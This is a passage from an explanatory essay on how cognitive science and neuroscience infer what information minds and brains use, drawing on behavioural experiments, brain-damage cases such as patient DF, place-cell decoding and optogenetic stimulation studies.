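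The complaint that the experiments were poor is stronger. Ten seconds of three games starting up exercise only some of the chip's functions, and each game mixes many operations. Good experimenters try to isolate one operation and use each result to design the next experiment. Jonas and Kording instead ran a set of standard analyses, which they call a "naïve use" of the methods. They agree that damaging the chip would have been more informative if they had controlled the exact code it was running, for example by making it perform the same sum at every step. On his project page, *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the aim as exposing deficiencies in what current techniques count as understanding. The study does that, but it doesn't show how much a more inventive researcher would have learned from the same chip.

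Single transistors are also a poor choice of part to damage if the components of interest contain dozens of them. Jonas and Kording grant that destroying the game system's entire graphics chip might reveal roughly what it is for, but they deny that knowing where a function is located amounts to understanding it. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes how one could work out what each module does and then use the wiring to put them together. But nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has the kind of hierarchy that makes this possible on a chip, which makes the brain harder to analyze this way than a chip.

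### Looking for an adder

Jonas and Kording remark that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. The simplest adder takes two binary digits and has two outputs. The sum wire is on when exactly one input is on, and the carry wire is on when both are:

| First input | Second input | Sum | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
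| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who suspects that the chip adds can search the recordings for four wires that follow this pattern, then force one input on and check whether the outputs change as the table requires. Adding longer numbers takes a slightly larger circuit, called a full adder, which has a third input for the carry from the neighbouring column. If eight full adders are connected in a row, each passing its carry to the next, it is reasonable to say that together they add eight-digit binary numbers. The simulator held all the necessary data from the start, but the standard analyses lacked a hypothesis about components and what they do with their contents.

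The Birmingham group, by contrast, had a detailed hypothesis of this kind but nothing like the chip's simulator in which to look for the parts. A design can explain grief if it would produce something like grief, but inferring the design from grief also requires ruling out the other designs that would produce it. Jonas and Kording call the range of possible models of the brain "unbelievably large".

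Some of those alternatives can be tested without examining the brain. If people have an attention filter whose threshold rises in an emergency, a mourner dealing with a burst pipe should have fewer intrusive thoughts during the emergency and more again afterwards, without deciding on either change. If the thoughts continued at the same rate throughout, that would be strong evidence against a variable threshold. A drop would be only weak evidence for one, because any theory in which attention is limited also predicts a drop.

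## Evidence from behaviour, errors and brain damage

A man who thinks the chemist's closes at five will leave home by half past four, tell a neighbour not to go after work, and wonder why the lights are still on at six. Someone who knows nothing about his brain can infer this belief from his behaviour and predict that telling him the real closing time will change all three responses. If he left at half past four but told the neighbour that the shop stayed open until seven, it would be a mistake to ascribe a single item of information to him. A better description would ascribe two items, each used by different components.

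An information-level description can therefore come well before any knowledge of the mechanism. Its claims about components, contents and roles imply what the system will do when someone changes the information, adds to it or damages part of the system. Psychologists tested such claims on animals and people long before they could record much from inside a brain. These tests start from a hypothesis about what information the system uses, unlike the standard analyses that Jonas and Kording ran on their chip.

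### Ten days in a maze without food

According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, an influential early theory of animal learning, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever the animal has just done there. The theory does not appeal to stored information about the world. It implies that a rat should gradually learn the right turns in a maze if it finds food at the end, but not if it finds nothing.

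In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 choice points once a day. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots the results for three groups over 22 days. One group always found food in the goal box, one never did, and one found food only from day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had found food every day.

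The rats are very unlikely to have learned 14 turns from one meal. They must have learned something about the maze during the first ten days, although their behaviour showed little sign of it. Psychologists call this latent learning, and Ormrod (2008) presents it as evidence that reward may matter less to learning than behaviourists had supposed.

At the information level, one component holds information about the way through the maze, another holds information about what is in the goal box, and a process that directs the rat's running uses both. On day 11, only the information about the goal box changed. If this description is right, rats that have always found food should slow down when the food stops but keep what they know about the maze, so a single new meal should restore their speed.

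Stimulus-response theorists could reply that the rats did receive some reward in the first ten days. Even the rats that never found food improved a little, and being taken out of the maze at the end may have been a small reward. Clark Hull, the best-known of these theorists, eventually argued that a small reward was enough to build the habit of turning the right way, and that food added an incentive to act on it. Edwin Guthrie had always held that a response becomes attached to a situation simply by occurring in it, without any need for reward.

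These replies show that the experiment did not refute every stimulus-response theory. But in his reply Hull gave up the idea that a reward works only by strengthening connections, and instead proposed two separate factors, habit and incentive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that what a rat has learned about a maze is separate from what makes the rat act on it.

It is much weaker evidence that the rats had a map, because a list of turns would have been just as useful on day 12. To distinguish a map from a list, one has to change the maze so that the old turns no longer work. In another experiment from 1930, Tolman and Honzik trained rats on three paths to food and then blocked a stretch that the two shorter paths shared. After running into the block on the shortest path, most of the rats took the longest path without trying the middle one. This is what one would expect if the rats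 had information about how the paths join.

### Searching a list of digits

Response times depend on the machinery that carries out a process, but the way they change as a person has more to remember can still show what information the process uses. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) used this idea to study how people retrieve information they remember easily.

Eight students saw a series of one to six digits, each for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds after the last digit, they got a warning signal and then a test digit. They pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it had not, then tried to recall the series in order. They pulled the wrong lever on 1.3 per cent of trials, so memory failures cannot explain the results.

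Each extra digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds (ms) to the average response. A straight line fits the averages almost perfectly:

response time ≈ 397 ms + 38 ms × number of digits in memory.

This gives 473 ms for two digits and 625 ms for six. In a second experiment, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits in mind for a long run of trials, and each additional digit again added 38 ms.

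Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, and that they go through the whole list even after finding a match. If they stopped at a match, a "yes" answer would need (*s* + 1)/2 comparisons on average for a list of *s* digits, and a "no" answer would need *s*. For a list of five digits, that is three comparisons for "yes" and five for "no". Response times for "yes" answers would then rise half as steeply with list length as those for "no" answers. Instead, the two slopes were nearly the same for lists of two to six digits.

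Sternberg's explanation for carrying on after a match is that checking whether a match has occurred might be slow and might interrupt the comparisons. It could then be quicker to run through the whole list and check once at the end.

Two further results are more informative about contents. In some versions, Sternberg varied how many digits called for a "no", but this did not change the average time. People therefore seem to search the list of "yes" digits rather than a list of "no" digits. He also gave people extra, irrelevant material to remember, and this did not change the effect of list length, so the process uses one particular list rather than everything in memory at the time.

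### How a parallel search can look serial

Sternberg considered whether people compare all the digits at once and answer when the slowest comparison ends. Adding digits would then still lengthen the average time, just as the last runner tends to finish later in a race with more runners. But if the comparisons are independent, each extra digit should add less time than the one before, and the times Sternberg measured rose too steeply to fit that pattern.

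This leaves out comparisons that depend on one another because they share a limited capacity. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, Townsend (1990) recalls that several researchers noticed this omission within a few years, and that he proved in the early 1970s that serial and parallel models could each produce the other's pattern of times.

A simple case shows how. Suppose that a comparison is equally likely to finish at any moment, however long it has been running, and that a serial process finishes comparisons at an average rate of *v*. Each takes 1/*v* on average, which is 38 ms here, and a list of *s* digits takes *s*/*v*. Now suppose that a parallel process starts all the comparisons together and divides the same capacity equally among those still running. When *k* of them are unfinished, each proceeds at a rate of *v*/*k*, so the rate at which one or another finishes is

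*k* × (*v*/*k*) = *v*.

The average wait for the next comparison to finish is 1/*v* at every stage, and the whole list again takes *s*/*v*. The two processes have the same distribution of times, so no number of extra trials of the same experiment would distinguish them.

Other experiments might. Townsend recommends finding two changes to a task that each slow down a different part of the process. Suppose that part A normally takes 100 ms and part B takes 120 ms, and that an experimenter can add 50 ms to either. If the person responds only when both parts are complete, the total times are:

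| | Serial, normal B | Serial, slowed B | Parallel, normal B | Parallel, slowed B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal A | 220 ms | 270 ms | 120 ms | 170 ms |
| Slowed A | 270 ms | 320 ms | 150 ms | 170 ms |

Slowing A always adds 50 ms to the serial process. It adds 30 ms to the parallel process when B is normal and nothing when B is slow, because the person has to wait for B anyway. The method works only if each change affects a single part, and the experimenter has to defend that assumption separately.

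Later work did not settle how people search a list. In *Comparing parallel and serial models*, Snodgrass and Townsend (1980) ran two experiments with five people on several memory and visual search tasks, and their results favoured a search that stops at a match. Defenders of Sternberg's model point out that many studies changed his procedure, for instance by showing all the digits at once. In *Effect of a simple experimental control*, Corbin and Marquer (2023) examine another detail of his procedure, the requirement to recall the series after each answer. They report that Sternberg's later estimates of the time each item added ranged from 35 to 45 ms.

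Townsend takes a straight line to show a limit on capacity. The information-level description is largely unaffected, because on either model a component holds the list and a process compares the test digit with its contents. Sternberg's times are good evidence for this description, but they are poor evidence for the order of the comparisons.

### Scanning an imaginary island

In 1978 Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues asked people to memorise a map of an imaginary island with seven places on it. They then pictured the map, focused on one place and scanned to another. The further apart the places were on the map, the longer the scan took. Pressbooks' *Theories of Mental Representation* uses this work to introduce a long dispute about mental images.

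Kosslyn thought that people were scanning something like a picture, in which places far apart on the map are also far apart. Pylyshyn suggested instead that people know it takes longer to look across a larger distance on a real map. When asked to imagine scanning, they would produce the times they believed real scanning would take, probably without realising it. He called this kind of belief tacit knowledge.

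To decide between such explanations, Pylyshyn uses his criterion for the mind's fixed architecture and asks whether scanning is "cognitively penetrable", meaning that it changes sensibly with people's beliefs and goals. A different understanding of the task should affect the times if they come from beliefs about scanning, but not if they come from a fixed feature of the brain's machinery. This tests an information-level claim, since the question is whether a process draws on certain contents.

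Pylyshyn's group had people picture a map and give the compass direction of one place from another, without asking them to imagine moving between the two. People did not take longer to answer when the places were further apart. Pylyshyn concluded that the content of people's beliefs and goals influences mental scanning, and that a fixed picture-like mechanism therefore cannot fully explain it. He still defended the same distinction between the mind's fixed architecture and what people know about seeing in *Mental imagery* (Pylyshyn, 2002).

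This test's obvious weakness is that new instructions may make people use a different process. Someone might give a compass direction from remembered facts about the island without scanning anything, and their answer would not show what happens when they do scan. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) reply that tacit knowledge is at most a partial explanation of the imagery results.

A better test keeps the task the same and changes only what people believe about it. Borst, Kievit and colleagues (2011) did this for mental rotation, in which people judge tilted shapes and take longer when the tilt is greater. They gave some participants instructions suggesting that they could turn a shape upright in a single step, but these participants' times still increased with the angle. This counts against tacit knowledge as a general account of imagery, unless the participants didn't believe the instructions.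 Pylyshyn could still be right about scanning, because scanning and rotation may draw on different information.

### Anderson's proof

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show that a mental image is a picture. Anderson (1978) argues in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone can never reveal the form of a representation, because a representation with a different form can always produce the same behaviour if different processes operate on it.

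Anderson divides a theory into three processes. *E* encodes a stimulus *S* as an internal state, *T* transforms that state, and *D* turns the result into a response, so the response is *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*))). Suppose that a rival theory uses another kind of representation, and that a rule *f* translates each state of the original theory into a different state of the rival, with *f*⁻¹ translating back. The rival's processes can then be

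*E\**(*S*) = *f*(*E*(*S*)), *T\** = *f T f*⁻¹ and *D\** = *D f*⁻¹.

The rival model encodes the stimulus in its own form. To transform a state, it translates the state back into the original model's form, applies *T* and translates the result into its own form. To respond, it translates the state back once more and applies *D*. The translations cancel, so the rival gives the same response as the original model to every stimulus.

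Anderson's example is the rotation of letters. In one model, a grid of ones and zeros represents a tilted R, and a process turns the grid a small angle at a time until the letter is upright. In the other, a set of statements gives the letter's lines, their lengths and their angles to an axis. A process could turn this R by repeatedly changing the stated direction of the axis by the same small angle. Both models would take longer if the letter were tilted further.

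Anderson argues that translating back and forth need not make the rival slower, because its machinery could be fast enough to compensate. He adds that nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out. In the cases he examined, there was also a simpler process that avoided the translations, as there is for the letter.

The proof requires the translation to preserve every distinction that the original theory makes. A theory whose representation of an R left out which way it faced could not reproduce the behaviour of people who distinguish an R from its mirror image, whatever processes it had. Behaviour can therefore rule out theories about what information a person keeps. An information-level description leaves the form of that information open, so Anderson's argument weakens it much less than it weakens a theory of mental pictures.

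Anderson points out that a theory in which the mind stores an exact counterpart of the stimulus could mimic almost any other by leaving all the interpretation until later. Such a theory would match its rivals on what a person can work out from what they saw, but differ on which component works it out or when. Tests like Townsend's can separate theories only by first restricting the processes those theories may use. Anderson thinks that simplicity and efficiency might help, perhaps even enough to show whether people have one code for words and pictures or two. But he expects that researchers will need evidence from the brain to establish whether a representation is like a picture or like a set of statements.

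### A woman who could post a card

In 1988, carbon monoxide from a faulty water heater nearly killed a 34-year-old woman known to researchers as DF. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) reports that she could still see colours and textures fairly well afterwards but could not recognise her husband by sight or tell a square block from an oblong one.

The Royal Society of Biology's *Unconscious Vision* recounts the incident that revealed what DF could still do. When an examiner held up a pencil, she correctly said that it was yellow but could only guess at its angle. When she then reached out and took it, her hand turned to the correct angle on the way.

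Goodale, Milner and colleagues reported formal tests of DF in 1991. Her answers were close to random when she had to turn a card to match the angle of a slot, but she had little trouble posting the card through it. She also opened her finger and thumb wider to pick up wider blocks, although she could not use them to show how wide a block was.

The simplest information-level description is that information about angle and width reached the components that guide her hand but not those she used to make judgements. Similarly, visitors got the right directions from the delivery robot's map while the robot drove to the locked door. Goodale and Milner identified the two sets of components with two pathways in the brain, a ventral stream for perception and a dorsal stream for action.

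DF's hand no longer opened according to a block's width when the block was taken away and she had to act out picking it up two seconds later. Healthy people can still match their grip to the block's width after 30 seconds. When DF pretended to pick up fruit, she opened her hand wider for an orange than for a strawberry, so she understood the task and remembered the sizes of familiar things. Goodale and Milner infer that the information about width that guides the hand lasts only briefly, and that acting from memory needs a perception of the block that DF never had.

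### Three challenges to the case of DF

Critics have questioned how normal DF's actions were. The original studies did not compare her with a proper group of healthy people of her age. In 2012 Marc Himmelbach and colleagues tested 20 healthy women and compared their results with DF's old scores. They concluded that her reaching and grasping were severely impaired, according to *Doubts cast on the influential dual-stream theory of visual processing* (Jarrett, 2012). Whitwell and colleagues describe her posting as slightly but significantly worse than the healthy women's, and accept that she also grasped less accurately than healthy people across several studies.

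They reply that the gap between her actions and her judgements was still far larger than in anyone else. This is enough to support the information-level claim, because her grip was clearly related to the width of the blocks, while her estimates of width were essentially unrelated to it. But it does not show that her dorsal stream was intact. Scans have shown damage there too, and she makes large errors when she reaches for things at the edge of her vision.

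Another challenge concerns the source of the information that guided DF's hand. In *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF*, Schenk (2012) had DF reach for a block that she saw in a mirror, with nothing behind the mirror to touch. Her grip no longer matched the width of the block. Schenk argued that DF normally relied on the feel of each block to correct for her poor vision.

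Whitwell and colleagues repeated the test with a real block behind the mirror. This block was always the same width, while the block she saw varied, so she could not learn from touch how wide to open her hand. Her grip still matched the width she saw. This is convincing evidence against the idea that touch supplied the missing information, though it also shows that she had to touch something for her vision to guide her grasp normally.

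Hesse, Bonnesen and colleagues (2021) question whether people use the slot's angle at all when posting a card, in *Card posting does not rely on visual orientation*. A person could instead steer the card's edges clear of the slot's edges, which would bring the card to roughly the right angle.

To test this, Hesse and colleagues used the oblique effect, the tendency of people to judge vertical and horizontal lines more accurately than slanted ones. Twenty healthy students either matched a card to the angle of a slot or posted the card through it. The slot was vertical, horizontal or at one of two slants. Matching errors were larger for the slanted slots, while posting errors depended mostly on how far the students had to turn their hand.

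Goodale and Milner's theory could explain this too, if the dorsal stream measures angles without the bias. But the theory also holds that people who act after a delay rely on the ventral stream, so the bias should then appear in posting. In a further experiment, 18 students waited one second without seeing the slot before they posted the card, and they still showed no oblique effect.

These results weaken the inference that DF's hand was guided by information about the angle she could not report, although they do not show how she posted cards, since everyone tested was healthy. She may have lost all information about angles but kept information about where edges are relative to her body. A similar doubt applies to the blocks, because a person might guide the thumb to one edge and the finger to the other without measuring the width. In either case, visual information that was unavailable for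 her judgements still guided her hand, but its content may differ from what Goodale and Milner supposed.

Hesse and Schenk (2014) also cast doubt on the claim that such information fades at once. In *Delayed action does not always require the ventral stream*, they retested DF on posting after a delay and concluded that a person can sometimes act from memory without the ventral stream, which she had lost.

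### Double dissociations without separate modules

DF's case alone might show only that reporting an angle is harder than posting a card. A damaged system could then fail at the harder task first, even if both tasks used the same components. To rule this out, neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which another patient has the opposite problem. People with optic ataxia, which usually follows damage to the dorsal stream, can often report what they see but reach for it inaccurately. Neither task can therefore be harder for everyone, so researchers usually infer that the tasks depend on separate components.

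David Plaut showed in "Double Dissociation without Modularity" (1995) that this inference can fail. He studied a neural network, which he had built with Tim Shallice, that read 40 written words, half concrete and half abstract, by way of their meanings. After brain damage, some patients read concrete words much better than abstract ones, and a few show the reverse. A natural explanation is that the brain has a separate store for each kind of word.

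The network had no such stores. It computed a rough meaning from the letters, and a set of "clean-up" units then adjusted that meaning until it matched a known word. The meanings of concrete words had several times as many features and relied more on this adjustment. Damage to the connections from the letters therefore impaired the reading of abstract words more, because the clean-up units could often still correct the meanings of concrete ones. Severe damage to the clean-up units impaired the reading of concrete words more.

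Plaut also damaged the same part of the network many times to the same degree, choosing the connections at random each time. The effects varied widely, and some cases favoured one kind of word while others favoured the other. Researchers who reported only their most striking patients could therefore find a double dissociation that was partly due to chance.

A double dissociation still counts against the idea that one task is just harder than the other. In Plaut's network, it also reflects a real difference in function, since one part computes a rough meaning and another corrects it. But an investigator who labelled these parts "abstract words" and "concrete words" would be wrong about their contents, much as it would be wrong to call a transistor in the game chip a Donkey Kong transistor.

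DF showed the same pattern over two decades of testing, so it is less likely to be due to chance than a single striking score would be. Whitwell and colleagues also cite JS, a patient with damage in a similar area and a similar gap between perceiving shapes and grasping them, although JS is clearly impaired at grasping too.

Tests of learning can add to the evidence from brain damage, as they do for the speakers of Evans's small language. Whitwell and colleagues let DF pick up each block immediately after she had estimated its width by eye, so she could feel how wrong she had been. If her estimates could have drawn on the visual information that guided her grasp, this feedback should gradually have taught her to use it, but her estimates did not improve.

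## Evidence from recording and intervening in brains

Tolman and Honzik's rats behaved as if they knew how the paths in their maze joined, but their behaviour did not indicate where in the brain they might hold that information. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, proposed the hippocampus. They lowered fine electrodes into this region in 23 rats and recorded from 76 cells while the rats ate, slept, groomed and walked about on a small platform.

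Eight of the cells fired only, or most, when the rat was in a particular part of the platform and facing a particular way. The clearest example was silent unless an experimenter also held the rat lightly but firmly by the shoulders. It fired strongly in only two of the positions tested, and it stopped when the experimenters turned off the lights. They looked for a single sight, sound or smell that could explain the cells' firing patterns, for instance by rotating the platform or switching off noisy fans, but did not find one.

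O'Keefe and Dostrovsky suggested that the hippocampus gives the rest of the brain a map of the rat's surroundings. Without this map, they proposed, a rat could follow fixed rules such as turning left at a junction, but could not get to a particular place from wherever it happened to be. Eight cells were limited evidence for this conclusion. The recordings showed that the cells' firing varied with the rat's position and direction, but not that any other part of the brain used the firing as a map.

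### Correlation, decoding and use

A state correlates with something if the two vary together. An experimenter can decode something from a system if they can work it out from measurements of the system's states. The system uses the information only if its other components depend on those states in a way that suits what the states are about.

For example, suppose the floors in the delivery robot's building differ, so its motors hum at a different pitch in each corridor. An engineer with a microphone could decode the robot's position from the pitch, but the robot has no microphone, so it doesn't use the hum. Fitting quieter motors would not change the robot's routes, whereas changing an entry in its map would.

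### A path decoded before the run

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, decoded places other than the rat's current location. Four rats searched a 2 m square arena with 36 small wells in its floor. The experimenters alternated between putting liquid chocolate in a "home" well, which changed each day, and putting it in a random well. The rats took shorter routes to the home well than to the random wells, so they evidently remembered where it was.

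Pfeiffer and Foster recorded from 103 to 250 place cells at once. While a rat ran, they measured *fᵢ*(*x*), the average firing rate of each cell *i* at each position *x*. They could then work backwards from firing to position. If cell *i* fires *nᵢ* times in a short period *τ*, the probability of each position is

P(*x* | firing) ∝ ∏ *fᵢ*(*x*)^*nᵢ* × exp(−*τ* Σ *fᵢ*(*x*)).

This assumes that the cells fire independently, that each cell's firing varies randomly around its average rate as a Poisson process, and that all positions are equally likely beforehand.

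Suppose there are two cells and two positions, A and B. Cell 1 fires 20 times a second at A and twice a second at B, and cell 2 does the reverse. The rates add up to 22 at both positions, so the last term makes no difference. If cell 1 fires once in 20 ms and cell 2 is silent, the odds in favour of A are 20 to 2, which gives A a probability of 0.91. If cell 1 fires twice and cell 2 is still silent, the odds are 400 to 4 and the probability is 0.99.

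When a rat paused, its place cells sometimes fired in short bursts. Pfeiffer and Foster found 2,028 of these bursts in which the position decoded from the cells' firing moved smoothly across the arena. They lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered up to 2 m. If the rat was away from the home well, the decoded paths ended there more often than at any other well, and on the second day they ended at the new home well.

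The paths also matched the rat's next route much better than its previous one. This was true even in the first 19 trials of a day, when each trip home started from a different well. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, the paths matched that route.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation with the rat's current position, because the decoded content predicted what the rat did next. It also supports the method's assumption that a cell's firing represents the same place whether the rat is running or sitting still. But Pfeiffer and Foster did not change the sequences, so they can't rule out that another part of the brain chose the route and sent the hippocampus a copy. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes without a working hippocampus if the goal stays in the same place. Pfeiffer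 and Foster changed the goal daily, which made it more likely that their rats needed the hippocampus, but the recordings alone can't establish that they did.

### What a decoder can find

Researchers who study human brains often treat successful decoding as evidence of content. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this assumption the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. Their main example is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue, typically more than 2 mm across. For example, people in a scanner might watch dots moving left or right. A program finds a weighted sum of the blocks' signals that separates the scans for leftward motion from those for rightward motion, and the researchers then test it on new scans.

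The dictum is attractive because neurons also add up their inputs with different weights, so if a weighted sum can separate left from right, another neuron could perhaps do the same. Ritchie and colleagues answer that the program will use any difference between the scans, whether or not the brain uses it. In one study, a program decoded motion with 86 per cent accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but only 65 per cent from V5, where most cells are selective for the direction of motion. Fewer than half the cells in V1 are sensitive to motion. The program seems to have done better there because of a bias in how V1's responses are distributed.

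A failure to decode information from a brain area can also mislead. Researchers could not use fMRI to decode which face a monkey was looking at, even in areas where single-cell recordings show that this information is strongly present.

Ritchie and colleagues find the dictum in several influential studies and reviews, which counters the reply that no careful scientist relies on it. A better defence is to connect decoding with behaviour. When people judged shapes in a 2007 experiment, a program could decode the type of shape from two visual regions. In one region, it succeeded only on trials that people got right, which suggests that their answers depended on that region. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence but do not think it is enough, because a region can carry information that the brain does not use but that correlates with information it does use.

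They recommend using a psychological model to predict behaviour from the arrangement of the activity patterns. For example, if a pattern lies close to the boundary between two categories, the person should take longer to classify the object, and two studies found this. This is an improvement, but it is still a correlation. If one region passes its patterns to a second and only the second controls the answer, the patterns in both may predict how long the answer takes.

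The case against the dictum is convincing for brain scans, but the motion example supports it less than it seems to. V1 holds information about motion and supplies it to V5, so the program did not find something the brain ignores. The example does show that the program's accuracy is a poor guide to which region specialises in what. The objection applies less to Pfeiffer and Foster's method, which uses the firing by which neurons affect one another. But there may be no neuron that combines that firing the way their formula does.

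Decoding also reveals little about the format in which information is stored, and Anderson made a similar argument about behaviour. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* used features of numbers' decimal form to decode them, even though they were stored in binary.

### Adding motion that was not on the screen

In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome changed the activity in V5 to test whether monkeys use it. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes this experiment and the work that led up to it. The monkeys watched a patch of flickering dots, some of which moved together in one direction while the rest moved at random. They then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights.

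Damaging a small part of V5 raised the proportion of dots that had to move together for the monkeys to judge their direction by a factor of three to eight. The effect was limited to the side of the visual field that the damaged area served, and judgements about stationary stripes were unaffected. Recordings from 60 cells in V5 showed that the responses of a single cell often distinguished the two directions about as well as the monkey did. The cells therefore carried enough information for the task, but this did not establish that the monkeys used it.

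Neighbouring cells in V5 prefer similar directions of motion, so a weak current can activate a group of cells with mostly similar preferences. The experimenters applied such a current on a random half of the trials, at 62 sites in three monkeys. The current significantly changed the monkey's reports at 30 sites, and at 29 of these it made the monkey report the cells' preferred direction more often.

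Newsome and colleagues express the size of the effect as the percentage of dots whose motion would have had the same influence. In one experiment, the current was equivalent to making an extra 7.7 per cent of the dots move in the preferred direction, and in another, 20.1 per cent. If the preferred direction in the second experiment was up and 10 per cent of the dots were moving down, the monkey would respond roughly as if 10 per cent were moving up.

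The current had little or no effect when the dots were in a part of the visual field that the stimulated cells did not respond to. This suggests that it was not simply pushing the monkey's eyes towards one of the lights, which should have worked wherever the dots were. At two sites only a quarter of a millimetre apart, where the cells responded most strongly to opposite directions of motion, the current shifted the reports in opposite directions. These results make it reasonable to ascribe to the cells the fairly specific content that something in a certain part of the scene is moving in a certain direction.

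### Making mice lick in the wrong place

Place cells for different locations are mixed together in the hippocampus, so an electric current cannot stimulate only the cells for one place. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, used light instead. They gave cells in the mouse hippocampus one protein that glows when the cell is active and another that lets light activate the cell.

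With its head held still, each mouse ran on a wheel to move along a 2 m virtual corridor. To earn sugar water, it had to stop for three seconds in a reward zone between 160 and 179 cm and lick at least three times. More than ten licks elsewhere ended the trial. In each session, Robinson and colleagues recorded about 600 cells and found about 140 that each fired when the mouse was in a particular part of the corridor. They then chose a group of cells to activate with a laser whenever the mouse passed the 105 cm point.

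| Cells activated at 105 cm | Sessions | Licking at that point | Time beyond the reward zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-zone place cells | 12 | Increased | Decreased |
| Start-zone place cells | 9 | No increase | Increased |
| Cells that were not place cells | 10 | No increase | No significant change |

The mice licked as they would in the reward zone, although the zone was still more than half a metre ahead. On average, only about 15 of the targeted reward-zone cells responded to the laser. Licking increased more in sessions where more of these cells responded, and the number that responded accounted for about a third of the variation between sessions (R² = 0.34). General excitement of the hippocampus cannot explain the increase, because the laser activated more cells in the third group than in either of the others.

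The start-zone cells are in some ways more informative. Nothing special happens in the start zone, so it is hard to interpret their activity as an instruction to lick or stop. Yet activating them made the mice more likely to run past the reward zone later in the trial, after the laser had stopped, as if they had further to go.

If the laser had completely replaced the mouse's information about its position, a mouse at 105 cm would have registered that it was at about 35 cm, the middle of the start zone, and expected the reward 70 cm past its actual location, beyond the end of the corridor. The mice overshot more often, but far from always. Robinson and colleagues suggest that some mice were partly keeping track of how far they had run, and that the sights along the corridor did not fully correct the error.

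### Place cells that a task does not need

Whether an animal uses its place cells also depends on the task. Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, trained rats to find food in one of six wells of sand, with a new correct well each day. In one version, the rats started from different sides of the arena and had to remember where the well was in the room. In the other, they started from the same side all day and could remember which way to go. When curtains hid the room, the first group did no better than chance, while the second did as well as before.

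In both groups, place cells that fired at the wells also fired in the start box during the ten seconds before a run. But silencing part of the hippocampus before the run led to errors only in the version of the task that required memory of the room. This is the clearest demonstration here that a brain region can carry information that the animal does not need for its current task. The demonstration is imperfect because the information also differed between the groups. The rats that could rely on a remembered direction had fewer place cells, and the activity of those cells in the start box often fitted two or more wells instead of one.

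### Unnatural states

Silencing cells shows whether an animal needs them for a task, while activating them shows how the rest of the brain responds to their activity. However, the activity produced this way may be unlike anything that occurs naturally. Robinson and colleagues' laser produced weaker responses than the cells' normal firing, so it did not overdrive them. But it activated them in five batches, one after another, at a place where most would have been silent, and it suppressed some other place cells.

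In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) report an experiment on mice which suggests that stimulation may not simply impose a pattern on the brain. They made cells sensitive to light if the cells were active while a mouse was avoiding a part of an arena where it got shocks. Two weeks later, shining light on these cells made seven mice avoid the corresponding part of a harmless arena. Ten control mice did not avoid it.

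When Jou and colleagues recorded from mice during such stimulation, place cells kept firing at their usual locations, and pairs of cells largely kept their tendency to fire together. In mice running for food, 22 per cent of the light-sensitive cells fired more, but so did 19 per cent of the others. Jou and colleagues conclude that the light prompts the network to produce one of its own patterns. That makes the state less unnatural, but it also means that the cells an experimenter activates may not be the ones carrying the content. The conclusion may not apply to Robinson's mice, because their laser was on for a second at a time, and Jou and colleagues mostly analysed activity after the first minute.

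Stimulation can also change what a cell responds to. In *Place and behavioral modulation of hippocampal neurons during immobility* (2026), researchers made single cells fire while an animal was kept still, and 11 of 44 cells then began to fire at that location. A sound alone had this effect on 2 of 80 cells. After Robinson and colleagues' stimulation, place cells across the network shifted their firing towards the middle of the corridor, and mice whose reward-zone cells had been activated licked less in the reward zone. A second round of stimulation would therefore have tested a slightly different map.

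Experimenters can reward an animal for producing a pattern of brain activity instead of imposing the pattern themselves. In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) decoded the activity of rats' place cells in real time and gave a reward when the cells represented a chosen location away from the rat. The rats learned to produce this activity without a cue and without going to the location. This is good evidence that rats have some control over which places their hippocampus represents. But the experimenters' equipment turned the activity into a reward, so the result does not show what the rest of the rat's brain does with the activity.

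### More than one content for the same effect

The reward-zone cells that Robinson and colleagues activated could hold the information that the mouse is at a certain place, or that sugar is available, just as the frog's detector could hold "small dark thing" or "food". The researchers estimate from earlier work that only one or two of the cells they activated in a session were of a rare type that responds to reward wherever it is. This makes "place" more likely, but it does not rule out a mixture, since many place cells may respond to the combination of a place and a reward.

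A further experiment could help show whether the cells are about the place or about sugar. The experimenters could move the reward to another part of the corridor, let the mice learn this, and then activate the cells for the old zone. The mice should still lick in response if the cells are about sugar, but not if they are about the place. The experimenters would first have to check that the cells still fired in the old zone, because place cells often change where they fire when a reward moves.

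The role of a content is uncertain in the same way. Pfeiffer and Foster's sequences might be options the rat is comparing, a plan it has adopted, or a forecast of what it is about to do. Experimenters could distinguish a forecast from the other two by changing a sequence before the run and seeing whether the rat changes its route. To distinguish an option from a plan, they would also need to find a process that can reject a sequence.

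### When tuning drifts

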